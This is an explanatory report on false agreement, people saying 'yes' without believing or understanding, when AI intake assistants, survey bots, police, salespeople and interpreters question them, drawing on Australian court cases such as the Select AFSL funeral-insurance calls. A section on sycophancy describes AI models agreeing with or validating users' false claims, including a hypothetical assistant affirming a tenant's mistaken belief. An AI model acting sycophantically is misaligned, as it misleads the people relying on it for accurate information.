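# Detecting false agreement when AI systems question people to establish facts

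## What is false agreement, and where do AI systems meet it?

False agreement occurs when someone appears to agree with a statement they do not believe, have not understood or have not considered. It is a problem for anyone who asks questions to establish facts and then acts on the answers, such as police officers, lawyers, doctors and survey interviewers. Conversational AI systems now do some of this questioning too.

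Suppose a tenant facing eviction contacts a legal aid office, and an automated intake assistant takes down the details. The assistant asks, "You got the notice in March, right?" The tenant says "yes". The assistant enters March as the date of the notice and then asks about the rent. A lawyer who opens the file a week later will see a date that appears to come from the tenant, although the tenant only said yes to the assistant's suggestion.

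### What the "yes" could mean

The tenant may say "yes" because she believes it. She remembers an envelope in March, and that memory fits the question. She could still have the month wrong, but the file would then contain an honest mistake rather than false agreement.

Her "yes" may also have little to do with what she believes about the date. It can mean "I heard you, go on", like "mm-hm" on the telephone. She may say it to be polite, since contradicting someone who is trying to help feels rude. She may be deferring to the questioner's apparent authority, perhaps assuming that the office already has the notice on its system and that the assistant knows better than she does. She may want to finish, having answered twenty questions on her lunch break. Or she may not have understood the question, for example because the landlord sent three letters and she doesn't know which of them counts as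 "the notice".

All of these are failures of reporting. If the tenant remembers the date, that memory is still intact, and a better question might bring it out. If she has not understood, somebody has to explain the word "notice" first. The motives also mix, and an answer given out of courtesy sounds like one given because the questioner is an authority figure. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission Submission* (2012) includes 1976 remarks by Justice Forster, an Australian judge, on Aboriginal people under questioning. He thought that courtesy led most of them to give the answer the questioner seemed to want, and that people who were not especially courteous did the same when they faced an authority figure such as a policeman.

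A question can also alter the person's memory. The question mentions March, the tenant pictures the letter arriving in March, and from then on she remembers it that way. Her "yes" is now sincere, and she would repeat it to the lawyer and probably to a judge. Strictly speaking, this isn't false agreement, because she believes the statement. It still matters here because one badly worded question can cause either problem, and the file will look the same in both cases. Asking her again helps much less when her memory has changed, because she will sincerely give the same answer.

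The closest evidence that AI questioners can change what people believe concerns opinions. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, describes an experiment with 2,243 US adults in which explaining one's reasoning on immigration or tariffs to a chatbot seemed to polarize views slightly. Such a shift in opinion is quite different from remembering a letter in the wrong month.

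### Forms of question

How much a "yes" can establish depends on the wording of the question. The table gives one example of each form of question, all from the tenant's case.

| Form | Example | What the reply can leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "When did you get the notice?" | Whether the date is right; a bare "yes" would at once show that something had gone wrong |
| Either/or | "Did the notice come in March or in April?" | After a "yes", which month |
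| Yes/no | "Did you get a notice?" | Whether both sides mean the same document |
| Leading | "What did you do after the notice came in March?" | Whether it came in March at all |
| Tag | "The notice came in March, didn't it?" | Whether she remembers the month or is going along |
| Negative | "Didn't you get a notice in March?" | Whether "yes" means "I did" or "that's right, I didn't" |
| Confirmation | "You said around Easter, so I have March. Is that correct?" | Whether she checked the month or let it pass |

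The forms overlap. A leading question suggests its own answer or assumes a fact not yet established, so a tag question, which adds "isn't it?" or "right?" to a statement, is usually leading as well. The assistant in the example asked a question of this type. A confirmation question states the system's reading of something the person has already said and asks them to approve it. It is sometimes a safeguard, but a tired tenant may approve "March" without noticing that it has replaced "Easter", which can fall in April.

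Human intake staff can use better wording. A worker at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, might ask, "When did you receive the eviction notice?" The example comes from the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025), which describes a student project to automate the intake interview.

Either/or questions can draw an unclear "yes" even though they offer a choice. In an Australian land claim trial, Justice O'Loughlin complained that lawyers kept asking Aboriginal witnesses questions like "Did you go out or did you stay at home?" and getting the answer "Uwa", meaning yes. Confusion followed while counsel and witness worked out which option the witness meant. The Australian Human Rights Commission quotes his complaint and advises courts to avoid either/or and negative questions with Aboriginal witnesses.

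Negative questions cause trouble because languages differ in what "yes" and "no" mean in reply. In *Polar Answers*, Enfield and Stivers distinguish two systems. In English, "no" in reply to "Do you not see them?" means that the speaker does not see them, because the word matches the negative content of the answer. In an "agree/disagree" system, the reply marks whether the proposition in the question is true, so a person who does not see them says "yes". A tenant who carries that habit into English could answer "yes" to "Did you not receive the notice?", meaning that she did not, and be recorded as having received it. She would have understood the question and reported her belief correctly by the rules of her first language.

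The tenant might also have said "Yes, March," which sounds firmer but repeats the assistant's own word. An echo answer, a reply that repeats words from the question, can seem to fit without showing that the speaker understood the question.

Follow-up questions, which survey researchers call probes, raise the same difficulty. A directive probe names a specific possibility ("Was that the pay-or-quit notice?"), while a non-directive probe asks for more without naming one ("Can you tell me more about the letter?"). Someone who doesn't know what a pay-or-quit notice is could still say yes to the directive probe.

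### Acquiescence, gratuitous concurrence, deference and sycophancy

Researchers in different fields have their own names for parts of this problem, and the names are not interchangeable.

Survey researchers use "acquiescence" to mean a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of the question's content. They disagree about how large the tendency is and what causes it. Because acquiescence is a pattern across answers, a single "yes" is not enough to show it. A researcher may suspect it if a tenant agrees that her landlord is quick with repairs and later agrees that he is slow with them.

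The term "gratuitous concurrence" comes from sociolinguistics, the study of language in social use. Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, defines it as saying yes to a question regardless of whether the speaker agrees with the proposition or even understands it. Observers have documented it among Aboriginal Australians since the mid-1800s. Unlike the survey term, which comes from patterns in questionnaire data, this one comes with an account of what the speaker is doing. Eades interprets the "yes" as a way for speakers to show that they are obliging and sociable, in the hope that things will then go well with the questioner. She adds that such habits can persist in people whose grammar is close to general Australian English. An AI system or a human reader of the transcript would therefore miss some of these cases by taking fluent sentences as a sign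 that a "yes" was reliable.

Deference is a reason for giving an answer, and it can lead to either of the other two. A person can defer and still be right. If the office really did have a copy of the notice dated in March, the tenant who trusted the assistant over her own memory would have agreed to something true, but it would still be wrong to record her as an independent source for it.

Sycophancy is the reverse of false agreement, in which the user goes along with the system. A sycophantic AI model tends to agree with, praise or validate its user at the expense of accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive or uncritical alignment with what a user asserts, whether about facts, judgments or feelings. The paper traces it to training data and to training goals that favor agreement, unlike human flattery, which involves a deliberate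 plan. If the tenant wrongly declares that no landlord can evict anyone in winter and the assistant tells her she is right, the assistant is being sycophantic. It is false agreement when the assistant proposes March and the tenant goes along.

The two can occur in one conversation. Once the tenant has said "yes" to the system's suggestion of March, the month counts as her assertion, and a system inclined to validate its user may then affirm it even though the system suggested it.

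Du and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that people rarely flatter AI systems in return, since a machine has no status or feelings and flattering it gains them nothing. This argument fits a person who brings requests to a chatbot and steers the conversation. It fits an intake interview less well, because there the assistant steers, on behalf of an office that will decide whether the tenant gets a lawyer, so she may well think that being agreeable will help. A tenant can also agree falsely without meaning to flatter, because she is tired or confused.

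### Where AI systems now ask the questions

Survey research offers some of the most detailed descriptions. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI interviewer that called 104 members of the SSRS Opinion Panel, a standing sample of US adults, in March and April 2025. Speech recognition turned each reply into text, a language model selected the next step, and synthetic speech delivered the next question. The full April questionnaire had 123 questions.

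In March the system sometimes resolved ambiguous answers without checking with the respondent. Someone offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" might say only "liberal", and the system would enter "somewhat liberal". For April, the developers had it ask again whenever more than one option might apply. Nobody had falsely agreed to anything, but as in the tenant's file, the record was more exact than the person had been. The change would not have helped the tenant, because it catches vague answers, and "yes" is a clear answer to "You got the notice in March, right?"

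AI systems also conduct interviews with more open questions. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that questioned members of two online panels under written instructions on neutrality and probing. Research assistants first stress-tested it by impersonating respondents who behaved oddly. During fieldwork, monitoring relied on respondents to flag problems. This is a poor way to detect false agreement, because someone who is saying yes to get to the end is unlikely to stop and report it, though it seems a reasonable way to find out about a rude or broken interviewer. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* reports a web experiment with 1,800 participants in which chatbots asked people to elaborate and sorted their open-ended replies into categories during the survey.

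Employers have adopted the technology on a larger scale. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to human recruiters or AI voice agents. The AI interviews were more consistent and collected more information relevant to hiring. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and those who got jobs were no less productive. These results are good for employers, but offers and productivity do not measure whether an applicant's "yes" to a particular question was true. Companies also use voice agents to interview existing staff. The startup Sona8 says its agents have conducted more than 10,000 of these interviews for over 20 organizations (Mitchell, 2026, *Sona8 launches AI voice agents for staff interviews*).

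For medical history-taking, a 2025 presentation from the U.S. Census Bureau offers design advice, which is weaker evidence than a working deployment. It suggests a chat format for topics where conversation helps people remember, such as medical history, past addresses, and pregnancy and childbirth. It also recommends buttons to save typing, but a tapped "Yes" carries even less information than a spoken one because it has no tone of voice.

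AI agents already answer phone calls in health insurance and public benefits. Vartabedian (2026) reports in *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* that eHealth, a US insurance agency, moved a voice agent from pilot to full-time use after struggling with its call volume, especially during Medicare's yearly enrollment period. According to AARP, the American organization for older people, callers to the US Social Security Administration's national helpline now reach an AI phone bot first.

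Legal intake is the setting closest to the tenant's. The Stanford Legal Design Lab describes a prototype that would interview people facing eviction, ask follow-up questions, and send staff the full transcript with a summary of key facts and dates. A human would then review both and make the important decisions. The reviewer would need the transcript to tell whether the client or the assistant first mentioned March. One sample follow-up asks whether the client has received court papers or just a pay-or-quit notice, and a confused client could easily answer "yes" to this either/or question. Legal aid staff worried that a cold interview would put off distressed clients, so on their advice the students also had the assistant thank people for sharing information. This is sensible and kind, but a client who had said yes out of politeness might take the thanks as a sign that she had answered correctly.

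This was a class project, and the Stanford Legal Design Lab (2026) wrote that none of a later group of student tools for legal teams was ready for wide release as of the summer. Other organizations have gone further. Bay Area Legal Services' *Meet Bailey B., the First-of-Its-Kind AI Tool Bridging the Justice Gap* (2026) announced a free assistant that helps Florida tenants with letters and forms. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*, a conference report on a company blog, describes a voice pilot in Virginia, where staff handle roughly 18,000 calls a year. Callers there explain the problem in their own words, which gives them less to agree with at the start. A text system at Mid-Missouri Legal Services lets users correct the AI's interpretation of what they typed, which helps people who notice an error and are willing to say so.

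L.E.S.L.Y., a legal referral line in Washington, D.C., has been launching in phases during 2026 at a center that has historically received about 1,300 calls a month. *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge* (Conrad, 2026) introduces it with an imagined caller who has lost public benefits. When the agent offers to connect her with organizations that can help, she is preoccupied and answers "Mhmm". Little is at stake in that reply, since she did ask for help. But a caller who politely agrees to the wrong thing would give none of the cues its developer mentions for passing a call to a human, which include high frustration, cursing, a raised voice and a request for a person.

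## What have police and court cases shown about "yes"?

Australian courts have been judging doubtful "yes" answers for about fifty years, mostly in cases where police, lawyers or salespeople questioned Aboriginal people in English. A person asked the questions every time, so these cases cannot show how people answer a machine. But unlike most surveys, they often include a recording of the exchange, and sometimes the person who said "yes" has explained under oath what they meant.

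### From fieldwork to the witness box

Kenneth Liberman, an American sociologist, introduced the term "gratuitous concurrence" after fieldwork with Western Desert people in central Australia. In *Understanding Interaction in Central Australia* (1985), he described how they would agree with white Australians they could not understand, to get through the encounter without friction.

Diana Eades has found the same habit among speakers of Aboriginal English, the varieties of English that many Aboriginal people use, some as their only language. She described it to a court in 2020 as an expert witness for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator. ASIC was suing a group of companies that sold funeral and life insurance by phone. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Select AFSL Pty Ltd (No 2)*, the judge, Abraham (2022), quoted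 her report and accepted her evidence.

According to Eades, a speaker who answers this way may mean to be polite, cooperative, compliant or even submissive. The agreement can also be superficial, temporary or contingent. A person might go along with something for now and say otherwise once they know more, without feeling that they have changed their story. A person can also concur gratuitously by nodding, or by saying "no" to a negative question such as "You didn't get a notice, did you?"

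The misunderstanding goes unnoticed because both people think the exchange went normally. Eades explained that in Anglo conversation an unqualified "yes", "mm" or "okay" counts as definite agreement, unlike "maybe" or "yes, I think so". So the questioner has no reason to ask again, and bases the next question on the answer. If the person answering later says something that doesn't fit, the questioner hears a contradiction, which in a police interview or cross-examination can make an honest person look like a liar.

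### The Anunga rules

Justice Forster's remarks about courtesy and authority come from *R v Anunga*, a 1976 decision of the Northern Territory's Supreme Court in which he set guidelines for police who question Aboriginal suspects. Police should bring in an interpreter unless the suspect is as fluent in English as an average person of English descent, and where possible a "prisoner's friend" whom the suspect trusts should be present. They should take great care not to suggest the answer they expect. Even after a confession, they should keep looking for other proof. Other guidelines cover food and drink, legal help, and not questioning people who are ill, drunk or tired.

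Forster gave special attention to the caution, the warning that a suspect need not answer and that anything said may become evidence. Police were used to reciting it and asking, "Do you understand?" He wanted them to explain it simply and then have the suspect say what it meant, phrase by phrase, before going on.

In *Coulthard v Steer* (1981) the same court refused to assume that an Aboriginal suspect had understood the caution merely because he said "yes" when asked. A suspect who has understood will say "yes", but so will one who has not understood and wants to be obliging or wants the officer to move on, so the answer doesn't show whether he understood. Jenny Blokland, a Northern Territory magistrate, still cited the case when deciding, after hearings that ended in February 2004, whether a particular style of caution met the Anunga rules.

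The Northern Territory police later wrote the rules into their General Orders, according to a High Court submission by the Aboriginal legal service NAAJA, whose predecessor appeared in the Anunga case. But *'You Don't Have to Say Anything'* (2019) reports evidence that many Aboriginal suspects in the Territory still don't understand the right to silence, and attributes much of this to the phrase in its title. If that is right, a better check would catch more misunderstandings, but police would still have to find clearer words. In *The King v Thompson (No 2)*, Lasry (2025) excluded a man's admissions in a dispute over whether police had cautioned him properly and whether he knew he could stay silent.

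An exchange recounted in a May 2026 ruling, *Manning v Wunungmurra* (Woodroffe, 2026), shows how little "yes" can establish. In July 2024, police with a drug warrant searched a house in Gapuwiyak, in Arnhem Land. An officer told Jennifer Wunungmurra that he could smell cannabis, and she replied, "I was selling couple." He cautioned her only after she said this. She nodded and softly said "Mah", a Yolngu word, and he did not ask her to repeat the caution back.

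Another officer later cautioned her again, and she said "yes" when he asked if she understood. He then asked whether she would have to answer if he put a question to her, and she said, "Ma. Yes." The correct answer was no, so a habitual "yes" could not pass as understanding. Her reply showed that her earlier "yes" was not enough to establish that she understood, but not whether she had misunderstood the caution or had simply kept agreeing.

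Woodroffe excluded the recording of the first officer's questioning, partly because the officer had cautioned her too late and had not had her repeat the caution. However, the judge did not find gratuitous concurrence, and saw no sign of "gratuitous responses" because the suspect had been able to deny things and ask for clarification. She had also supplied the words about selling herself, which is a good reason to treat her admission differently from a bare "yes". Her denials are a weaker reason, as the insurance case will show.

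### Gene Gibson's confession

Police in Western Australia did not follow the Anunga rules when they questioned Gene Gibson, a young man from the remote desert community of Kiwirrkurra. They suspected him of killing Josh Warneke in Broome in 2010 and interviewed him more than two years later. He confessed, but in *Western Australia v Gibson* (2014), Justice Hall ruled the confession inadmissible.

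The ruling forced prosecutors to drop the murder charge, according to SBS's *WA court open to manslaughter acquittal for cognitively impaired man*. Gibson instead went to prison for manslaughter, sentenced to seven and a half years, until an appeal court quashed the conviction in April 2017.

The Corruption and Crime Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, had by then examined the investigation in its *Report on Operation Aviemore* (2015). *Indigenous Australian Gene Gibson was lost in translation* (2018) recounts that one of the interviewing officers admitted that "the whole process was a mess" and that he had been out of his depth despite good intentions. Several police officers told the commission that they knew little about Aboriginal culture. Gibson had told his former school principal that he didn't do it.

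The case can't establish whether Gibson's confession was gratuitous concurrence. He told the police one thing and someone he knew another, which is consistent with it, but he also had a cognitive impairment and difficulty with English, and either could make a confession unreliable. The case does show that a doubtful answer can lead to a murder charge once investigators accept it.

### The call to Mr Mirrawana

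Recordings survive of nearly every step in the insurance case. On 23 March 2015 Patrick Hoey, a salesman for the Select group, telephoned David Mirrawana in Maningrida, a remote community in Arnhem Land. Mirrawana was about 68, a senior law man and church minister who spoke English as at least his ninth language. He told Hoey at the start that a cyclone was coming. When Hoey began to describe the insurance, Mirrawana said that he was misunderstanding and asked Hoey to "maybe speak slowly". Hoey slowed down briefly, then sped up again.

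Near the end, Hoey asked whether Mirrawana was happy and had understood everything they had discussed. He spoke fast and asked two questions at once, since a person can be happy about something he has not understood. Mirrawana said, "Sorry?", which was the most useful reply in the exchange because it showed that he had not caught the question. Hoey dropped the question and asked about a postal address. Mirrawana said, "Yep, yep." That answer was probably reliable, as people tend to know where their mail arrives, but Hoey learned nothing from it about the insurance.

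Hoey then congratulated Mirrawana on getting himself covered and asked again whether he was happy and had understood, adding "is that correct?" Hoey was now treating the sale as finished, so saying "no" would have meant undoing something Mirrawana had just been congratulated for. Mirrawana said, "No worries," a friendly phrase Australians use to accept thanks or go along with a request. It didn't answer whether he understood the funeral policy.

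Hoey seems to have noticed that "No worries" was not quite an answer, because he asked, "Is that a clear yes?" To follow this question, Mirrawana had to realize that his reply had not been explicit enough and that "clear" meant "unambiguous". He said, "All clear." Hoey repeated the words approvingly, and Mirrawana added, "I got all the key, yeah."

Eades concluded from the last remark that Mirrawana had misheard the question about a clear yes. His "All clear" was therefore probably gratuitous concurrence, an echo answer that kept the conversation moving. She considered this typical of people with only partial command of a language.

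The check failed because it called for the same answer in firmer words and didn't require Mirrawana to show what he thought he had agreed to. If Hoey had asked Mirrawana what would happen to his bank account, the misunderstanding would probably have come out at once, because Mirrawana thought money would be coming in.

A difficulty with Eades's reading is that Abraham reproduced the exchange twice, from transcripts that differ. In the other version, Mirrawana's last words are "I got all that clear, yeah", which is fairly ordinary and gives less reason to think he had misheard. But Mirrawana's own evidence supports Eades's conclusion in either case. He recalled that when he said "all clear" he was "just copying" what Hoey had said.

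### What he thought he was agreeing to

In his affidavit, Mirrawana gave several reasons for saying yes during one phone call. He was worried about the cyclone and was saying yes without listening, and he was "sick and tired" of the questions. He also felt forced, which he traced to his youth, when white men were his bosses and his family taught him never to say no to a white man. He said he still felt a bit scared to say no to one. Eades's words "compliance" and "submissiveness" fit this better than "politeness" does.

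He had also misunderstood the offer. When Hoey gave the price as $66.63 a fortnight, Mirrawana said "Yeah, yeah", believing that he would receive that amount. Hoey later listed the benefits, which were payments to the family, and then said, "that money is going to come out fortnightly", which could easily be taken to mean another payment to them. So some of Mirrawana's assent was sincere, but he was agreeing to a different deal from the one Hoey was offering.

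Mirrawana did not say yes to everything. When Hoey checked that he wasn't a professional athlete or a kickboxer, Mirrawana said he was neither and added that he was probably too old. When Hoey asked whether he lived in Galawinku, Mirrawana corrected him. These were concrete questions about his own life, and he answered them fully. So denials and requests for clarification, like those in the Wunungmurra case, cannot by themselves rule out gratuitous concurrence elsewhere in the same conversation.

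About a week later, Mirrawana took a letter from the company to Deborah Armstrong, a financial counsellor who had worked with him since 2013. He told her that a stranger, whom he took to be from the government, had promised him money. She and an Aboriginal colleague went through the documents with him and explained that the policy would pay only if he died. Armstrong then checked his bank account online and showed him that the company had already taken a payment. He said he did not want the policy.

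### What the judge decided

The companies eventually admitted that the sales call was unconscionable, which in law means roughly that it was so far outside acceptable business conduct as to offend conscience. Abraham also found that Hoey had made four false or misleading representations and had coerced Mirrawana into buying. She held that Hoey could not have believed the yeses were genuine agreement. She wrote that this was apparent from the call itself, and that Eades's evidence supported the finding but was not necessary to it.

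One of the companies' main objections was that sales agents had never heard of gratuitous concurrence. But an ordinary listener could tell that something was wrong without having heard of it, because a man had said that he was misunderstanding, had asked the caller to slow down and had given answers that didn't fit the questions.

The companies also argued that when customers indicated they wanted the product, and nobody had forced them, the agent could assume they meant it. Abraham called this simplistic. Once there were warning signs, the agent had to take further steps to make sure the customer understood.

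ASIC's case concerned 14 customers, ten of them Indigenous, and Abraham found at least one breach of the law in relation to each. Several calls included the same request for a "clear yes":

| Customer | What she said first | What the agent did | What she said in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathy Marika | "I confirm, yeah", when asked if she had received and heard a recorded statement | Asked three times for a clear "yes" | "Yes" |
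| Georgina Gaykamangu | "I'm not sure yet", when asked if she had understood everything | Repeated the question, then asked, "Is that a clear yes?" | "Yes" |
| Cynthia Mirniyowan | No answer, when asked to authorize payments | Said that he needed a clear yes | "Yes" |

Marika's agent told her he needed a clear yes "for the recording". She gave one, but she was only confirming that she had heard a rapid legal summary of the policy, and nobody asked if she had understood it. She was partly deaf, and said that in those years she sometimes nodded or agreed when she could not hear people properly. An automated interviewer that repeats a question until its software registers the word "yes" would make the same mistake.

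Gaykamangu's answer is the most troubling of the three, because "I'm not sure yet" was honest and easy to understand, but the agent treated it as an obstacle. Abraham thought such exchanges were designed to take away the customer's ability to object.

Asking people directly whether they understood did no better. Geraldine Campbell's agent asked her to confirm that she had understood everything. By then, when asked whether she could afford the policy, she had said three times that she had already done it yesterday. She had also not corrected him when he called her "sir". Abraham held that asking her to confirm was not a reasonable attempt to find out whether she understood.

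However, Abraham did not treat a lack of understanding as coercion. She rejected the coercion claims for Campbell, Mirniyowan and two other customers for whom Eades had found gratuitous concurrence, Jennifer Yalumul and Edmund Nundhirribala. Yalumul said "yep" just to keep the call going, and Nundhirribala said "yeah" just to say something. Abraham accepted that the agents who called them had taken unfair advantage of them, but she required proof of pressure that removed their freedom to choose. In the calls to Mirrawana and Gaykamangu, she found such pressure largely in the agents' repeated mentions of relatives and friends who had supposedly bought the same insurance.

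### A company that wanted to hear "yes"

The agents had strong reasons not to check whether a "yes" meant agreement. They earned commission, and a leader board ranked their sales throughout the day. Managers made those who had sold nothing wear an inflatable doughnut. When Hoey called Mirrawana, he was competing for a cruise and a Vespa scooter, and he won both.

The group also had a quality team, which checked 15 to 17 percent of sales calls each month in 2015. It passed calls that Abraham thought should plainly have failed, and at times it seemed to assess whether the agent had followed the script rather than whether the call was any good. A reviewer of Mirniyowan's call did fault the agent for not getting a clear yes to start the policy, and noted that the "yes" he extracted about payments sounded unsure. But the team's checks on individual calls missed that an unusual number of funeral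 insurance sales during 2015 were in 43 postcodes with many Indigenous residents. The insurer behind the policies noticed this pattern in October 2016.

The Federal Court of Australia gave its penalty judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Select AFSL Pty Ltd (No 3)*, on 4 July 2023. The court declared that two of the companies had misled and coerced Mirrawana and treated him unconscionably. It also declared that Russell Howden, the sole director, had breached his duty of care by promoting the sales prizes and failing to prevent the resulting breaches of the law.

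### How far the analysis reaches

Eades gave her opinions as probabilities and never claimed to know what anyone was thinking. She concluded that Mirrawana had "more probably than not" used gratuitous concurrence, and that a particular answer was "probably" an instance of it. She based these opinions on patterns across whole calls, comparing what people said, and did not say, with the questions they were asked. A single "yes" without the surrounding conversation would have given her very little evidence. She also considered evidence about people's languages, schooling and circumstances.

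Abraham recorded that Eades found varying degrees of gratuitous concurrence in seven customers' calls. It was less marked for Mirniyowan, and Eades found only one example for her partner, Derek Wurrawilya. For both customers, she had to use other calls because the main one did not contain enough. Mirniyowan knew by the end that she had bought insurance but did not understand what kind, so a person can really agree to the main point while falsely agreeing to the details.

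The companies' barrister questioned Eades about how complex her analysis was and how long it had taken. The challenge was fair, because a salesperson has seconds to judge an answer, while Eades had recordings, transcripts and background evidence. She replied that forming a less formal view would not take a huge amount of time, and pointed to the "many, many red flags" in the conversations. Her reply is convincing for Mirrawana, who said outright that he was misunderstanding, but less so for Wurrawilya's single example, which a listener could easily miss.

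The transcripts left out some of the evidence. Abraham noted that the recording of Mirrawana's call revealed things a reader of the transcript might miss, such as slow, confused speech and a tone that changed what his answers meant. Yalumul often paused for a long time before a barely audible "yep". What such silences mean is a separate question.

The barrister also suggested to Eades, correctly, that Aboriginal people are not a homogeneous group. ASIC did not argue that being Indigenous alone made someone vulnerable or their "yes" unreliable, and Abraham judged each customer on the evidence about that person and that call. Whether a questioner should ever treat group membership as a warning sign is a harder question that belongs with methods of detection.

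The customers' accounts of their own answers are a useful check on the expert's reading, and the companies chose not to cross-examine them. But the customers swore their affidavits in 2019, about four years after most of the sales, and for a lawsuit about those sales. ASIC also took these particular calls to court because it believed they had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the group's other customers gave a clear yes and meant it.

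## What changes when an interpreter carries the questions?

David Mirrawana took the insurance call in English, without an interpreter. An interpreter could have told him that the money would be leaving his account, and a suspect with his level of English would have had one under the Anunga guidelines. But an interpreter also rewords every question and answer, which can change the meaning of a "yes". Since the 1980s, researchers have measured some of these changes, mostly with Spanish speakers in American and Australian courts.

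### The pressure in the question

A lawyer who asks "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" is pushing for a yes. An American court interpreter put this to a witness as "¿Hizo usted un reporte de este incidente?", which only asks whether the witness made a report. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson took the example from a set of 504 leading questions, all handled by the same interpreter. She judged that the interpreter rendered half of them inaccurately, either by leaving out the suggestive part or by making the question more or less leading.

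Sandra Hale, an Australian interpreting researcher, describes that study alongside her own work in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*. In her study, 13 Spanish-English interpreters in New South Wales handled a total of 1,957 questions and omitted tags such as "didn't you?" 52 percent of the time. In other court cases, interpreters almost always dropped the "well", "now" and "you see" that lawyers used to open their questions. Those words make a question more confrontational in cross-examination.

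Hale thinks interpreters often leave out tags such as "did you?" because they want to save the court's time or don't realize that tags matter. Spanish also lacks close equivalents for some English tags, so leaving one out can be the right choice. "You went home, did you?", said in a falling tone, conveys suspicion, but a Spanish tag would turn it into a sincere request for information. Hale recommends opening with "Así que" ("So") instead.

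When an interpreter softens a question, it may help a deferential witness by giving her less to go along with. But the court has heard the lawyer's version and may think that she agreed, or held out, under pressure she never felt. False agreement is harder to detect when the interpreter makes a neutral question leading, because a record kept only in English will show a fair question followed by a "yes", with no sign that the interpreter suggested the answer.

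These studies counted changes in real hearings, so they can't show how many answers would have differed with a better rendering. They also cover only one pair of languages.

### The certainty in the answer

Interpreters change answers too. Hale compared 1,379 answers from Spanish-speaking witnesses in 17 court cases with the English versions the courts heard. The English had considerably fewer hedges ("I think", "maybe"), fillers and repetitions than the Spanish, but considerably more hesitations and grammatical errors. Some interpreters consistently tidied up their witnesses' answers, others made the witnesses sound less sure, and a third group did both with no obvious pattern.

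An interpreter who drops a hedge, turning "yes, I think so" into "yes", removes the listener's best reason to ask again. Interpreters can also add a hesitation, which can cast doubt on an answer that the witness gave firmly.

Hale then had volunteers playing jurors rate four witnesses from different versions of the same testimony. A polished English version, without hedges or hesitations, scored highest for credibility, competence and intelligence. A version that kept the witnesses' own manner of speaking got almost the same ratings as the original Spanish got from Spanish speakers. So an interpreter can convey the doubt in an answer, though the witness may seem less credible as a result. The experiment was small, and Hale wants others to repeat it with larger samples and other languages.

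The problem found in the early studies persists. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialised Experts in Court*, had 50 Mandarin-English interpreters interpret a mock drug trial over Zoom. Two raters scored how well each interpreter kept features such as hedges, fillers and shifts in politeness. If the defendant said "我觉得" ("I think") and the interpreter turned the answer into a plain statement, the raters counted the rendering as only partly accurate.

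More experienced interpreters did better. Those working in consecutive mode, where the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause, lost less than simultaneous interpreters, who talk while listening. Most of the 50 interpreters said they would reproduce such features, but one less qualified interpreter admitted to leaving out many of the "uhs" because "we weren't sure if they mattered". The paper is inconsistent on whether seeing the speaker helped.

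### When the interpreter is also the questioner

In American police stations, the interpreter is sometimes a police officer who speaks some Spanish. Berk-Seligson (2009), in *Coerced Confessions*, analyzed interrogations of Hispanic suspects accused of murder, child molestation and kidnapping. The suspects spoke limited English, and the officers spoke equally limited Spanish and were unwilling to stay in the interpreter's role. She found that some suspects answered "yes" when the exchange made it clear that they were not really affirming anything. She calls this gratuitous concurrence and connects it with the deference that people from certain Latin American backgrounds show to those of higher authority and status.

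She also reviewed 34 years of appeal cases involving police interpreters and concluded that using an officer as interpreter puts a suspect's Miranda rights at risk. These are the rights to silence and to a lawyer, which American police must explain before questioning someone in custody.

An apparent confession can rest on a misunderstanding. In *Confession to Make*, Filipović (2021) examined 50 police interviews from the United Kingdom and 50 interrogations from California, some in one language and some interpreted. Seventeen contained a confession or an admission. She judged 11 of these inadvertent, meaning that the suspects did not seem fully aware of making them or that the police had inferred them. Police forces chose which transcripts to release, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

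In one of the Californian cases, an officer interpreted for a colleague who was questioning a man about serious sexual offenses. The man was crying and had asked them nine times to stop. When asked whether everything his accuser had said was true, he replied in Spanish that he didn't know, and that maybe she had said more. The officer's English version added, "I just answered what you wanted me to," which has no equivalent in the Spanish. The added sentence plainly describes false agreement, but the colleague answered, "Ok, so you answered all the questions". The two officers agreed that they had a confession.

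Another suspect said of a victim who later died, "se me cayó en las gradas", roughly "she fell from me on the steps". This construction marks the fall as unintended. The interpreter translated it as "I dropped her on the steps." Filipović considers "dropped" a legitimate choice, but in English it can describe an accident or a deliberate act. When the officer asked, "Where did you drop her?", the interpreter used "botaste", which means "threw". The suspect answered, "Here." He may only have been pointing out where she fell, but by answering he seemed to accept that he had thrown her.

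Slides from NMTIA (2026), an association of translators and interpreters in New Mexico, reproduce a similar exchange and credit it to Filipović. The police ask, "Did you drop her or did she fall?" The suspect answers, "Sí, se me cayó", meaning that she fell, but the interpreter reports, "Yes, I dropped her."

### "You didn't sign it?"

A literal translation can also go wrong. Suppose the landlord says the tenant signed an agreement to move out, and someone asks the tenant, "You didn't sign it?" Her reply depends on which of the two answering systems she uses.

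| What happened | Reply in the usual English system | Reply in an agree/disagree system |
|---|---|---|
| She signed | "Yes" (I did) | "No" (that's wrong, I did) |
| She did not sign | "No" (I didn't) | "Yes" (that's right, I didn't) |

Linguists usually put Japanese in the agree/disagree group. A Japanese-speaking tenant who never signed could truthfully answer "hai", and an interpreter who translated it as "yes" would make her seem to confirm the landlord's story. Translating it as "no" would convey the tenant's meaning to the lawyer, though it is the opposite of the word she used.

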